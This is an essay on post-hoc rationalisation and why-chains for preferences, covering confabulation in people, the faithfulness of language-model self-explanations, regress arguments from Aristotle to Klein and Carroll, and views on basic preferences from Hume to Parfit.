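# Reasons for preferences and where they run out: post-hoc rationalisation in people and language models

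## What a why-question about a preference asks for

To prefer one thing to another is to want it more, and usually to choose it when both are available. People can usually give a reason for a preference, and a listener can then ask for the reason behind that reason. A series of reasons, each followed by another "why?", is a why-chain. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about where such a chain could end. In the 1970s psychologists took up the separate question of whether the reasons people give for their choices match what produced those choices. Computer scientists now study the same question in large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can write out reasons for their answers.

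Here is a short why-chain. A woman has viewed two flats and prefers flat A to flat B. Her friend asks why, and she says flat A is lighter. The friend asks why she likes a light flat, and she says light lifts her mood. The friend asks why she wants to be in a good mood, and she says it feels better than a bad one. When the friend asks "why?" once more, she has nothing to add.

Someone who asks "why?" about a preference may want to know what supports it or what produced it. These can sound like one question because the same words are used to ask both.

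### Support and cause

Asked why she chose flat A over another flat, a woman first says that it is brighter. A friend who doubts her choice wants to know whether there are good reasons to choose flat A. He can learn a good deal about that without knowing anything about her mind, by comparing the light in the two flats and considering how much rent the extra light is worth. This would tell a psychologist little about what made her choose flat A. The psychologist would ask whether she would still have chosen it if the flats had been equally bright, and might notice other possible influences, such as the coffee the letting agent had just brewed in flat A's kitchen.

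The friend is asking for a justifying reason, which is a consideration that counts in favour of a preference or choice, whether or not it motivated anyone. Philosophers more often call this a normative reason, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), most of them take such reasons to be facts. If flat A is no lighter than flat B, then being lighter can't be a reason to prefer it. A justifying reason can also be outweighed. Flat A's light counts in its favour, but its rent may count against it, so she can have a good reason for a choice that is a mistake overall.

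A motivating reason is the consideration someone actually based their choice on, which may differ from the reasons that favour the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it. But a corrupt minister may introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, in which case reducing obesity is still a good reason for the tax but isn't her motivating reason.

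The cause of a choice is a broader notion that covers whatever produced the choice, including things that are nobody's reason. Gascón (2021), in *Why Did You Really Do It?*, borrows examples from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy: a man yawns because someone next to him yawned, another snaps at a colleague because of a medicine he is taking, and a third gives a student too high a grade because her neat clothes have swayed him without his noticing. None of them treated the yawn, the medicine or the clothes as a reason for what they did. The coffee in flat A could affect a choice in the same way.

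It is harder to say how motivating reasons relate to causes. A person can have a reason for doing something, do it, and yet not do it for that reason. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) made this point central to an argument he first published in 1963. The woman might want light, believe that flat A has it, and take flat A, but take it because of the coffee. On Davidson's view, light would be her reason if that desire and belief together caused her choice. Many philosophers now object to treating a motivating reason as a state of mind, because people choosing a flat think mostly about the flat and hardly at all about their own beliefs. Shakespeare's Othello is the standard test case. He would cite Desdemona's infidelity as his reason for killing her, but it never happened, so his belief in it explains the killing. The dispute can stay open here because, on either view, a woman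 who gives light as her motivating reason is making a claim about what moved her, and she can be wrong.

She can also be right that light influenced her choice but wrong about which flat is brighter. If she saw flat B on an overcast morning and it is actually the brighter of the two, no fact about light supports her choice.

Her second answer, that light lifts her mood, is about a liking, whereas the first was about a choice. Likings can have justifying reasons too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coming election, which can be a reason to register to vote and also a reason to fear that things will get worse. If light does lift her mood, that is a reason to like it, but it may not be why she likes it. She may have felt better in bright rooms for years and learned to look for them. Or she may like light because she grew up in a house with large windows, and would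 like it even if it didn't lift her mood. In the second case, her answer is true and supports the liking but doesn't explain where it came from.

By the third answer, what supports her preference is clearly different from what caused it. The support runs from the flat to what she wants it for: the light, then her mood, then feeling better. The causes go back in time through the viewing, her childhood and the workings of her nervous system, and they don't stop when she runs out of answers. Her silence may mean that she wants to feel better for no further reason, which would make this a basic preference, but it can't mean that nothing caused her to want it. Davidson observes that when people say they did something "for no reason", they can mean that they had no further reason beyond wanting to do it. No discovery about her nervous system would by itself settle whether a chain of support may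 end like that, or must go round in a circle or on for ever.

### Reasons that come after the choice

Suppose the friend raises the subject weeks later, when she has signed the lease, and points out that flat A costs more. She would like the choice to look sensible, and says that it is lighter. This is post-hoc rationalisation: producing a reason after a choice to make it look justified, whatever caused the choice. (Davidson uses "rationalization" for any explanation of an action by the agent's own reason, with no hint of suspicion. The everyday word is the suspicious one.)

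A rationalisation in this sense may still be true. She may have forgotten the viewing, looked for a respectable reason and named the light, which really was what attracted her. She is right by luck, since she would have given the same answer if the coffee had attracted her. Some definitions exclude such cases. On the definition Gascón takes from the philosopher Robert Audi, a person rationalises an action when he offers a reason for it, presents it as rational in view of that reason, and does not thereby explain why he did it. A man who says he refuses peppers for his health, when he simply dislikes them, meets all three conditions.

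Even the man with the peppers may be giving a correct justification, if peppers are in fact bad for him, a point Gascón emphasises. Anyone can test a justification without looking into motives, by checking whether the reason is true and whether the speaker applies it consistently. If the woman cites light in favour of flat A but last month turned down a brighter flat that was otherwise the same, she is applying her reason inconsistently, which weakens her justification whatever her motives were. Gascón concludes that people should give motives much less weight when they judge justifications. That seems reasonable for the friend, but it doesn't help the psychologist, who wanted to know what happened.

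Confabulation, which belongs to the psychologist's enquiry, is a false account of one's own choice or state, given without intent to deceive or awareness that it is made up. If the coffee swayed her but she sincerely says she chose flat A for its light, she is confabulating. Flat A may well be lighter, so her account can be a sound justification even though it is wrong about the cause. In a well-known experiment, people praised the knit of one pair of stockings when all the pairs were identical, so the knit neither explained nor justified their choice.

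Philosophers disagree about how to define confabulation, as *Confabulation and rational obligations for self knowledge* acknowledges, and several put more weight on poor grounds than on falsehood. Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, treats confabulations as normally false but allows that one may accidentally match what happened. By that definition, the woman who got the right answer by luck was also confabulating. The narrower definition, which requires falsehood, is easier to use in experiments because a false account is easier to detect than one that is true by luck.

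Jefferson also distinguishes confabulation, which mainly serves to explain oneself to oneself, from rationalisation, which mainly serves to justify. Her example is someone who walks past a beggar in freezing rain and gives nothing. She could say that she was cold and didn't want to dig out her wallet, and add that giving would have been wrong anyway because the money would have been spent on drugs. She would then be rationalising without confabulating, because she offers a justification but admits that it was not her motive. Jefferson thinks this takes a special kind of detachment. More commonly, people present the justification as their motive, and then confabulation and rationalisation are very hard to tell apart from outside.

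None of this casts doubt on the woman's preference for flat A. *Stranger than Fiction* (2017), an Imperfect Cognitions blog post on everyday confabulation, points out that people who confabulate generally know what they chose. But they lack evidence about the process behind the choice.

### How a language model comes to explain itself

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of writing, and then usually train it further to follow instructions. If someone gives the model descriptions of the two flats and asks for a choice with a reason, the same loop produces both the choice and the reason, with no separate stage for reporting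 on the computation.

The order of the answer and the explanation matters. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) compares both orders. In "predict-then-explain", the model first outputs "flat A" and then a self-explanation, its statement of why it gave that answer. By then "flat A" is part of the text, so the explanation is a new computation that takes the answer as input. A person who reads the signed lease and the descriptions of the two flats, and then has to say what was attractive about flat A, is in a roughly similar position. The model's explanation may still be accurate, though the procedure doesn't guarantee it. The model can draw on the descriptions, and intermediate results from the earlier text can feed into the later computation, so whatever led to "flat A" may also lead to an accurate explanation of it.

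In "explain-then-predict", which researchers now call chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning before its answer. It computes the answer from text that includes the reasons, so the reasons can be among the causes of the answer. Siegel and colleagues observed that answers tend to be more confident in this order, which is consistent with the reasoning text having some effect. This doesn't show that the particular reason given made the difference, because the model might already have been on course to choose flat A before it wrote anything about light.

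An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it matches the process that produced the choice. "Because it is lighter" is plausible from almost anyone, since people commonly want lighter things. It is plausible from a model too, because the model learned from text in which people give such explanations. Siegel and colleagues point out that if models and people reach their answers in different ways, a model that imitates human explanations may reveal little about its own computation.

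Researchers can partly test whether an explanation is faithful. One method is to insert a word into the input, such as "quiet" into the description of flat A, and see whether the choice changes. If it does and the explanation doesn't mention quiet, the explanation has left out something that mattered. But a model can always pass this test by repeating the whole description as its explanation, which doesn't tell the reader which features affected the choice. Siegel and colleagues therefore measure the correlation, over many insertions, between whether the word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Explanations score above zero in expectation only if they mention the words that matter more often than the words that don't. Even a good score covers only the kind of influence the experimenter thought to test.

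### Predicting a choice and explaining it

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers who use language models to account for human decisions often treat three different achievements as one. The first is decision prediction, where the model uses information about the woman to predict that she will take flat A, and she does. The second is rationale generation, where the model writes that she values light and readers find this convincing. The third, decision explanation, is more demanding because it requires good evidence that the account matches what actually generated or shaped her choice.

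They are kept apart because a system can succeed at the first two and fail at the last. For example, one program could guess "flat A" from her age and budget, and a second could take that guess and write a sensible paragraph about light. The prediction would be good and the paragraph would read well, but the paragraph would have no connection with her choice except that it came afterwards. Wang wants researchers to state exactly what an account is supposed to track, then run tests that this pair of programs would fail. If the claim is that she attended to the light, researchers could vary the light and see whether her choice changes with it. They could also tell the second program that she took flat B and see whether it writes an equally good paragraph about flat B.

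*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* is a position paper and reports no experiment. It considers the objection that people's accounts of their choices are unreliable too, so it would be unfair to hold models to a higher standard. Wang replies that psychologists already treat verbal reports as data that need checking, so the comparison is a reason for caution about models as well. The reply seems right, and it suggests that the distinction applies to people too. The woman herself may predict which flat she will like next, and give an excellent rationale for taking the last one, without knowing why she took it. Models add a further complication, because a model's text could be faithful to its own computation and still be wrong about the woman.

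The why-chain raises a problem about what supports a preference, confabulation raises one about what caused it, and neither problem implies the other. The woman could be right at every step about what moved her and still run out of reasons to give. Even if philosophers found a final reason that needed no other behind it, and she could recite the whole chain down to it, the coffee might still be why she took the flat. It would therefore be a mistake to treat running out of reasons as a sign that the speaker was making things up, or a made-up answer as a sign that no good reason existed.

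They may meet at the end of the chain, though, if the speaker has run out of reasons and supplies one anyway. It is uncomfortable to say "I don't know" about one's own preference. Jefferson notes that "I felt like it" doesn't satisfy people either, because it gives at most a cause and no reason. Bortolotti (2018) argues in *Stranger than fiction* that a badly grounded explanation can have advantages over none, since it helps people to see themselves as competent and largely coherent. So when the friend asks his last "why?", the woman might say that cheerful people get more done. That could be true, and it could even be a good reason to want a cheerful mood. But if it occurred to her only because he kept asking, it had no part in her wanting one. A language model trained to follow instructions will usually output another reason each time someone requests one, and nobody can tell from the number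 of reasons how many of them had any part in the answer.

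## Why a chain of reasons must stop, circle or go on for ever

The woman with the two flats gave her friend three answers before she ran out. A more talkative person might have kept going, but an old argument, based on counting rather than psychology, suggests that this would only have put off the difficulty.

Suppose that her preference for flat A has good support. Three claims about that support all look reasonable:

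1. Everything in the chain, from the preference onwards, needs a further reason behind it.
2. No reason supports itself, either directly or through a loop of other reasons.
3. She has only finitely many reasons.

They can't all be true. Suppose she has only five considerations: light, mood, feeling better, getting work done and earning money. She prefers flat A for its light, which she wants for her mood. She wants a good mood because it feels better, wants to feel better because she then gets more work done, and wants to get work done because it earns money. She also needs a reason for wanting money, but this sixth reason has to be one of the same five. If she says that money would let her rent a light flat, her reasons form a loop. If she says that she wants money because it is money, she is using a reason to support itself.

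A stock of *n* considerations can fill at most *n* places in the chain without repetition, so even with fifty, a repeat must come by the fifty-first place. Giving two reasons at once does not help, because each needs its own reason and the same limit applies along every branch.

Any two of the claims can be true together. If money needs no further reason, the chain stops there. If loops can give support, money can lead back to light. If she has endlessly many reasons, she never has to repeat one. We could also accept all three claims and conclude that her preference never had good support, roughly as the ancient sceptics did with beliefs. Sextus Empiricus argued that if every proof needs another proof, the argument has no starting point and people should suspend judgement. Philosophers call the problem Agrippa's trilemma, after another ancient sceptic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's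 *Skepticism* presents the main theories about the structure of knowledge as answers to it.

Most of this literature concerns beliefs, where a good reason makes the belief more likely to be true. A reason for a preference has to show that something is worth wanting. Both kinds of chain must stop, circle or go on for ever, since the argument for this depends only on one thing supporting another. But the three options are not equally attractive for beliefs and preferences.

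### Stopping points, mutual support and endless reasons

Foundationalism is the view that some beliefs have support that doesn't come from other beliefs, and that the rest depend on these. Aristotle held this view about knowledge, and it remains dominant. An obvious objection is that the stopping point looks arbitrary. Klein (2006), in *Human knowledge and the infinite progress of reasoning*, makes this objection through a conversation between Fred, a foundationalist, and Sally, a sceptic. Fred gives reasons until he reaches a belief that he calls basic. Sally asks why he may stop there when he gave reasons for all the others. Fred has to name a feature that distinguishes basic beliefs, for example that they report his own sensations. She then asks whether beliefs with that feature are likely to be true. If he says no, or that the odds are even, he shouldn't base his other beliefs on them.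 If he says yes, he has given a reason for the belief he called basic, and the chain has continued.

Klein also imagines a "Wednesday foundationalist", who treats any belief he acquires on a Wednesday as basic. Nobody holds this view, because nobody thinks beliefs acquired on a Wednesday are especially likely to be true. Real foundationalists choose features that they think indicate truth, and Klein thinks this implicitly supplies the further reason.

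A foundationalist can reply that a belief may be supported because it has the right feature, whether or not Fred can say so. Someone who sees a hand in front of her face knows it is there without having a theory of eyesight. Klein grants that adults, small children and dogs all know many things in this way, and that foundationalism might even be correct about what gives a proposition its support. But he argues that people who have set out to examine their beliefs and keep only those that deserve it can't decline to answer Sally's question. That seems right about Fred. It is less clear that it applies to the woman, who was choosing a flat and had not set out to examine everything she wants.

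Coherentism is the view that beliefs can support one another. In the simplest version they do so in a circle, which Klein compares to basketball players standing in a circle and passing a ball. Passing explains how each player gets the ball from another, but not where the ball came from. Preferences can also form a circle. A man buys timber to build shelves, wants the shelves to hold his carpentry manuals, and reads the manuals to learn how to build shelves. Each reason makes sense, but together they give him no reason to start.

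Coherentists such as Laurence BonJour, writing in the 1980s, therefore gave up the idea that one belief passes support to another. They held that a set of beliefs is supported as a whole when its members fit together, and that each belief is supported because it belongs to the set. Klein replies that this is foundationalism with a single step, since Sally can now ask whether beliefs that fit together are likely to be true. A coherentist about preferences can add that people achieve their aims more easily when those aims don't conflict. But that is one more reason, and the friend can ask why achieving those aims is good.

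Two beliefs can each be a reason for the other without circularity, as long as a single argument doesn't use both directions. In Klein's example, someone may on one occasion cite "Jones owns a Ford" as a reason to think that Jones owns a car, and on another cite "Jones owns a car" as a reason to think that he owns a Ford. Which belief serves as the reason depends on which one is in question.

Klein defends infinitism, the view that a proposition has support only when an endless series of reasons, with no repeats, is available for it. The usual objection is that people have finite minds. Klein answers that a reason can be available to people who have never thought of it. Suppose he believes that Helena is the capital of Montana but can't remember why. He could look it up in an almanac, and the reason he would find there is available to him now, much as money in a bank account is available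 to an owner who doesn't know about it. People only have to go as far through the series as the occasion requires, and in practice they stop because the questioner is satisfied or because they are tired and hungry. Klein accepts that, on this view, nobody ever finishes justifying a belief.

Klein must also answer Sextus's complaint about the missing starting point. He thinks it treats support like land, which somebody must own before anyone can pass it on. In his view, support arises from the endless series, and no proposition had it first. This resembles the coherentist's answer, so Sally could presumably ask the same question about endless series that she asked about coherent sets. An infinitist can accept the question and look for another reason, because infinitists never claimed that anything was basic.

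The hardest objection to answer seems to be that the endless series may not exist. Wright (2013) argues that to resist the sceptic, an infinitist must give some reason to think that at least one belief has such a series behind it. Klein had said that ordinary, unfinished justification for believing in the series is enough. Wright examines ways of getting evidence for an endless series without completing one, and concludes that they fail. Preferences seem to have even fewer reasons behind them than beliefs do. We can keep finding reasons for a belief about Montana in almanacs, witness reports and instrument readings, but it is hard to think of even nine reasons for the woman to want to feel better.

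An endless series of the wrong kind is also too easy to build. She could say that flat A has more than one good feature because it has more than two, more than two because it has more than three, and so on. Klein needs an account of what makes one thing a genuine reason for another. He points out that his rivals need one too, and that infinitism can adopt whichever account turns out best.

### When a further "why?" does damage

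An endless series of reasons is harmless if each reason only has to have another available to support it. But if a person has to produce that other reason first, they can never give any reason at all. Counting works the same way. People can count to three even though every whole number has a larger one after it. If a rule allowed them to say a number only after they had said the next larger one, they could never say any number, because there would be nowhere to begin.

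On Klein's reading, Aristotle argues that if people could know something only by inferring it from something else they knew, and each inference took time, they would never finish the infinite series and so would know nothing. Klein agrees that beliefs can't come about through an endless series of inferences. The causes of a belief may well start with a perception or a memory that wasn't inferred. But he denies that the reasons for the belief must stop there, because people can look for a reason for a belief they already hold.

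The woman didn't need to establish why feeling better is worth wanting before she could prefer flat A. On Klein's view, she only needs to have a reason available if the question comes up. An available reason may be one she hasn't thought of yet, so if infinitism is right, some of what supports her preference can't have motivated it.

### Doubts that need grounds of their own

In the trilemma, the questioner can keep asking "why?" without justifying the question, while the speaker must find something new to say each time. The philosopher Michael Williams rejects this arrangement, and Cíntora and Ornelas (2013) set out the contrast he draws in *Trading one Kind of Dogmatism for Another*. On a "prior grounding" conception, people are entitled to a belief only once they have grounds for it, which leads directly to the trilemma. On the "default and challenge" conception that Williams prefers,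 people are entitled to some beliefs from the outset, and a challenger needs grounds for the challenge. Janvid (2010) explains that this sometimes reverses the burden of proof. A default belief isn't certain, and it can lose its status and become open to reasonable doubt.

In *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein (1969) considers the sentence "I know I have a brain". He has never seen his brain, but everything supports his having one and nothing counts against it, and he writes, "Grounds for doubt are lacking!" He also admits that a surgeon might open his skull and find it empty, so he isn't claiming proof. In another note he observes that doubting itself presupposes certainty. Whenever people test one thing, they leave something else untested. Cintora (2011) quotes Wittgenstein's note about Napoleon, in which historians check the stories about him but not whether every report rests on forgery or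 on some deception of the senses.

In the example of the flats, this makes the friend's last "why?" a weak challenge. Merely repeating the word gives her no reason for doubt, so she can reasonably say that she just wants to feel better. If he said instead, "You always overspend when you're cheerful," she would have something to answer, and might even decide that a good mood mattered less to her than she had thought.

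Cíntora and Ornelas object that such defaults are arbitrary stipulations. The objection has some force, since people can't always agree on what needs no defence. But unlike a stipulation, a default can be overturned by evidence. Klein notes that "I have never been on the moon" counted as bedrock when Wittgenstein was writing, although we can easily imagine circumstances in which someone would have to give reasons for it. He suspects that foundationalists have mistaken points where stopping is nearly always legitimate for points where it always is. He and Williams would then agree about most actual conversations but disagree about whether a further reason has to be available when nobody has good grounds to ask for one.

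Williams's proposal applies only to questions about what supports a preference. A psychologist who asks what produced the preference isn't challenging anyone, and needs no grounds beyond curiosity.

### The man who exercises for his health

The practical version of the argument starts from what people want. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle notes that people make bridles for riding, and that military riding serves strategy, which aims at victory. He argues that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and desire would be "empty and vain", so they must want something for its own sake.

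Some two thousand years later the Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson made this point through a series of questions and answers. In *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections* (1728) he calls a truth that moves someone to act an "exciting" reason, which is close to a motivating reason. A man who is asked why he wants wealth can say that it brings pleasure and ease, but if he is then asked why he wants pleasure, he has no further exciting reason to give. A selfless soldier can say that he risks his life for his country, and that he serves his country because it is a valuable part of mankind, but then he has no further exciting reason either. Hutcheson argues that if ultimate ends had exciting reasons too, there would be no ultimate ends, and we would want each thing for the sake of another in an infinite series.

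Hutcheson then considers another answer the pleasure-seeker might give: "I have an instinct to pursue my own happiness." He accepts that this is true but denies that it is the man's reason, because the instinct itself moves the man, not his thought about it. In the same way, the proposition that rhubarb strengthens the stomach is true, but it is the rhubarb that does the strengthening. For Hutcheson, then, the chain ends in a cause, although the questioner had asked for another reason.

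The best-known version of this argument is in Hume's *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). A man exercises because he wants to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. Or he may say that he needs health for his work, work for money, and money for pleasure. Hume says it is absurd to ask for a reason beyond that.

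Hume says that the series can't go on for ever but gives little explanation. Earlier in the appendix, he remarks that if people were wholly indifferent to an end, they would be indifferent to the means as well, which helps to explain why. A man who wants a bridle only for riding stops wanting it when he stops wanting to ride. If he wanted everything in that way, each desire would depend on a further one, and it is hard to see what he would be aiming at. Klein's defence of endless reasons doesn't transfer easily to this case. A reason that the believer hasn't yet thought of may support a belief, but an aim that a person doesn't yet have can't make him want a bridle today. The argument for a stopping point therefore seems sound for things that people want purely as means.

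Even if every chain of reasons stops somewhere, the chains need not all stop in the same place, just as every bus route has a last stop but no single stop has to be the last on every route. Critics have often accused Aristotle of inferring that they do, because he moves quickly from ends in general to "the chief good". But his argument begins with an "if", and a few chapters later he allows that there may be several final ends. He argues separately that happiness is the most final of them, because people choose honour, pleasure and reason partly for themselves and partly for the sake of happiness, but nobody chooses happiness for the sake of those. Hutcheson explicitly warns against assuming one great end. He says that people who eat grapes want that particular pleasure and have no further aim, such as contributing to the greatest possible sum of happiness.

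Aristotle's remark about honour and pleasure also makes any why-chain harder to interpret. If someone can want a thing both for itself and for what it leads to, a further answer doesn't show that the thing named in the previous answer was only a means. The woman might want a good mood for its own sake and also because she works better in one. A friend who hears her give the second reason could wrongly conclude that it is her only one.

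Hume draws a stronger conclusion, that reason can never account for ultimate ends and that they appeal entirely to human sentiment. But the regress shows at most that an ultimate end gets no support from a further end. Someone could agree and still hold that what pain is like gives everyone a reason to avoid it, whatever else avoiding it leads to. To rule this out, Hume needs the further premise that reason only discovers facts and shows people how to get what they already want. He argues for that premise elsewhere in the appendix.

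Hume's own account of belief shows why the extra premise matters. The blog post *Hume's Infinite Regress Arguments* (2016) compares the exercise passage with one from his earlier *Treatise*, in which he argues that inferences about causes must also stop, at something the person sees or remembers, and that no room for doubt remains there. So on his view a chain of beliefs can stop at an excellent ground, which means that the fact that a chain of desires stops can't show that its last desire has no ground.

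### Achilles and the Tortoise

Someone can also accept a reason without accepting the conclusion it supports. Lewis Carroll, the logician who wrote the Alice books, published a short dialogue about this, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, in the journal *Mind* in 1895. The Tortoise accepts two premises: (A) things that are equal to the same are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of this triangle are equal to the same. It does not accept the conclusion, (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other, and asks Achilles to force it to do so by logic.

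Achilles says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise asks him to write this down as a further premise, C. It then accepts A, B and C, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles replies that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts that too, once Achilles has written it down as D. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has nearly filled his notebook. By the Tortoise's count, he has written a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

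In a why-chain, each answer becomes the next thing to be questioned, so the friend who is told about light then asks about light. The Tortoise instead wants a reason to accept the step from the premises, A and B, to the conclusion, Z. Whenever Achilles supplies one, the Tortoise adds it to the premises and asks about the new, longer step. Foundationalism doesn't help, because the Tortoise never asks why A or B is true, and it would still not accept Z however secure they were. An endless supply of reasons doesn't help either, since Achilles has one and still can't get the Tortoise to accept Z. This regress is the ruinous kind, because the Tortoise insists on having each new premise before it will draw the conclusion.

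According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), no logician replied in print during Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers now regard the dialogue as a classic. Epoché Magazine's *What's Wrong with Lewis Carroll's Tortoise* gives a common diagnosis, that Achilles goes wrong when he lets the argument's validity become one more proposition. Platonic Realms' *Carroll’s Paradox* draws the lesson that people have to grant a rule of inference before they can reach any conclusion. Granting a rule in this sense means being ready to infer by it, and writing the rule down as a premise doesn't make anyone ready to do so.

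The woman could get stuck in the same way. She might agree that flat A is lighter, that light lifts her mood and that she wants a good mood, and then ask why any of this should lead her to prefer flat A. Her friend could tell her that people who want something have a reason to prefer what brings it about. She could accept that too and ask again. At some point she has to let the reasons she already has affect what she prefers, and her friend can't do that for her by giving her another reason.

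## Whether the last preference in the chain needs a reason

Once the woman with the two flats has said that a good mood feels better than a bad one, she has no more reasons to give. Her friend may feel that a reason is still missing, while the woman may think that people can want to feel better without one. Which of them is right depends on what a basic preference is, and philosophers disagree about that.

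### Two ways of giving no reason

In *Intention*, the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of "why?" applies, roughly the sense that asks for the agent's reason. An agent can reject the question instead of giving a reason. Suppose that a colleague had also applied for flat A, and that the woman got it by signing first. If he asks why she took it from him, she can say, "I didn't know I was doing that." She is denying that she intentionally took the flat from him. She signed the lease intentionally, so "Why did you sign?" still applies. Anscombe observes that one action can have many descriptions, and that people may know what they are doing under some but not others.

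Someone who says they did something "for no particular reason" accepts that the question "Why?" applies, and answers it. Anscombe compares this to answering "none" when someone asks how much money is in your pocket. She thinks that someone who says "I don't know why I did it" also accepts that the question applies. A person who doodles during a meeting could give either answer.

The woman answers in this second way at the end of her chain. If the friend had instead asked why she chose the flat that smelled of coffee, and she had never noticed the smell, she could have rejected the question, because the smell was not her reason.

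"For no particular reason" doesn't always make sense as an answer. Anscombe thinks that if a man carefully spread all his green books out on the roof and said he had no particular reason, we wouldn't understand him, although his words are good English. If nobody ever gave any other answer, the question "why?", as a request for someone's reasons for acting, wouldn't exist, and neither would intentional action. Anscombe criticises Aristotle's argument for a final end, but she agrees that some chains of reasons have to exist.

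### Preferences as brute facts

Hume and his followers wouldn't fault the woman for having no answer. Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, reconstructs the argument from the *Treatise*. We use reason to discover what is true or false, either by comparing ideas, as in arithmetic, or by finding out matters of fact, such as what causes what. Unlike the belief that flat A is lighter, wanting light can't be false, because a want doesn't represent anything as being so. The woman can therefore use reason to correct her beliefs about the flats and work out how to get what she wants, but reason gives no grounds for criticising the want itself.

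Hume accepted that it is not contrary to reason for him to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer what he knows to be a lesser good for himself to a greater one.

Piper finds the same model of rationality in modern economics and decision theory, where people act rationally if they pursue their ends efficiently, whatever those ends are. Standard decision theory also requires preferences to be consistent. Suppose the woman prefers flat A to flat B, flat B to flat C, and flat C to flat A. If she starts with flat C, she should be willing to pay £10 to swap it for B, another £10 to swap B for A, and another £10 to swap A for C. She is then back where she started and £30 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. But if she consistently preferred the darkest flat, the theory would not count her preference as irrational.

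If a person's preferences are consistent, a decision theorist can represent them with numbers called utilities, giving a higher number to whatever the person prefers. If she prefers flat A, it gets the higher number because of that preference, so the number is not the last reason in her chain.

This account excludes too little. Piper borrows the philosopher John Rawls's example of a man who wants nothing more than to count blades of grass. Another example is the reclusive billionaire Howard Hughes, who in Piper's telling spent his last years drugged in a dark, dirty, sealed room, watching old films and accumulating money and land. Under the model, anyone who pursues such ends efficiently is rational. Many Hume scholars have tried to show that Hume put limits on rational ends elsewhere in the *Treatise*. Piper argues that the texts don't support these readings and that the objection stands.

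A Humean can reply that we may call such a life sad or unhealthy without calling it irrational. That seems fair as a point about the word "irrational", but it doesn't settle whether Hughes had a reason to open the curtains even if doing so would have served nothing he wanted. The Humean has to say that he had none.

### Something worth wanting

Anscombe thought people can't intelligibly want just anything. She imagines a man who announces that he wants a saucer of mud. When asked what for, he says he doesn't want it for anything; he just wants it. Unless we dismiss him, we will try to find out what he sees in it. Perhaps he enjoys the feel of mud, or it symbolises something for him. Anscombe calls such an answer a desirability characterisation, a description of how the thing seems good to the person who wants it. She argues that once he has given one, it no longer makes sense to keep asking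 "What for?"

On this account, the woman has already given an adequate answer, because "It feels better" is a desirability characterisation. By asking for another, the friend shows that he has missed the first. This also partly answers the complaint that any stopping point is arbitrary. The chain may stop when a listener can see what is good about the thing wanted, so it may stop at feeling better but not at a saucer of mud.

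A desirability characterisation makes a want intelligible without justifying it. *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes Anscombe as requiring that the person see what he wants "under the aspect of some good", and that this good be one of the many real forms of good. He can still be mistaken about how to get it. If the man wants mud because he thinks it will cure his rash, he may be wrong about mud, but health is a real good. The want doesn't have to be decent either. One of her examples is a Nazi who thinks it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour killing Jews. Asking him a further "What for?" would be pointless because he has already told us what he sees in it, but she insists that people can still attack his reasoning.

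People also have urges in which they see no good at all. Some people at the edge of a cliff feel an impulse to jump, though they don't wish to die or to fly. Others go back to check a locked door for the fifth time while thinking it pointless. Anscombe's defenders can say that these are not wants in her sense, but a Humean will suspect them of defining "want" to protect the theory. The Humean can add that our failure to understand the man who wants a saucer of mud may be a fact about us rather than about his want.

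In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) goes further than Anscombe by making a claim about what justifies a want. He contrasts desire-based theories, on which all practical reasons come from what people want, with value-based theories, on which they come from facts about what is worth achieving. Both often support the same choice, since people mostly want things that are in some way worth having, but they differ on what makes it the right choice. If the woman wants to feel better, then on a desire-based theory that desire gives her a reason to choose the lighter flat. For Parfit, the reason lies in whatever makes feeling better worth wanting, and she would still have it if she became so depressed that she stopped wanting to feel better. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds the related view that desiring something usually involves seeing some feature of it as a reason.

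If they are right, her last preference has a reason that doesn't refer to any further aim. This is consistent with the regress argument, which showed only that a chain of aims must end.

Parfit's main argument is that desire-based theorists can't account for reasons to have one desire rather than another. He had earlier imagined a man who cares in the normal way about every part of his future except Tuesdays. The man would rather have agony next Tuesday than mild pain on Wednesday. He knows that he will be the one who suffers, that the agony will hurt as much as on any other day, and that the names of the days are a convention. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as anyone would. Parfit holds that the day being a Tuesday is no reason to prefer agony, and that it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.

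The philosopher Sharon Street has defended the man. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports a reading of the case in which his preferences change at midnight, then rejects it in favour of another. On that first reading, he schedules the operation on Monday for Tuesday, then bitterly regrets it on Tuesday, so his earlier and later selves work against each other. He might pay on Monday to book the operation and pay again on Tuesday morning to postpone it. A Humean can agree that something has gone wrong without saying that any single preference is irrational. To test Parfit's claim properly, we would need a man who stands by his choice throughout the agony, and it is harder to be sure what such a man would be like or whether he would be irrational.

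The value-based theorist also has to say where explanation stops. Parfit holds that nobody can define a reason in other terms, and that saying something "counts in favour" of an act is only another way of saying that it is a reason for it. If the friend asks why the badness of pain should count in favour of avoiding it, Parfit can explain no further than Hume could. But Parfit, unlike Hume, can say that agony is a reason for a preference while the day of the week is not, and that seems to be the real attraction of his view.

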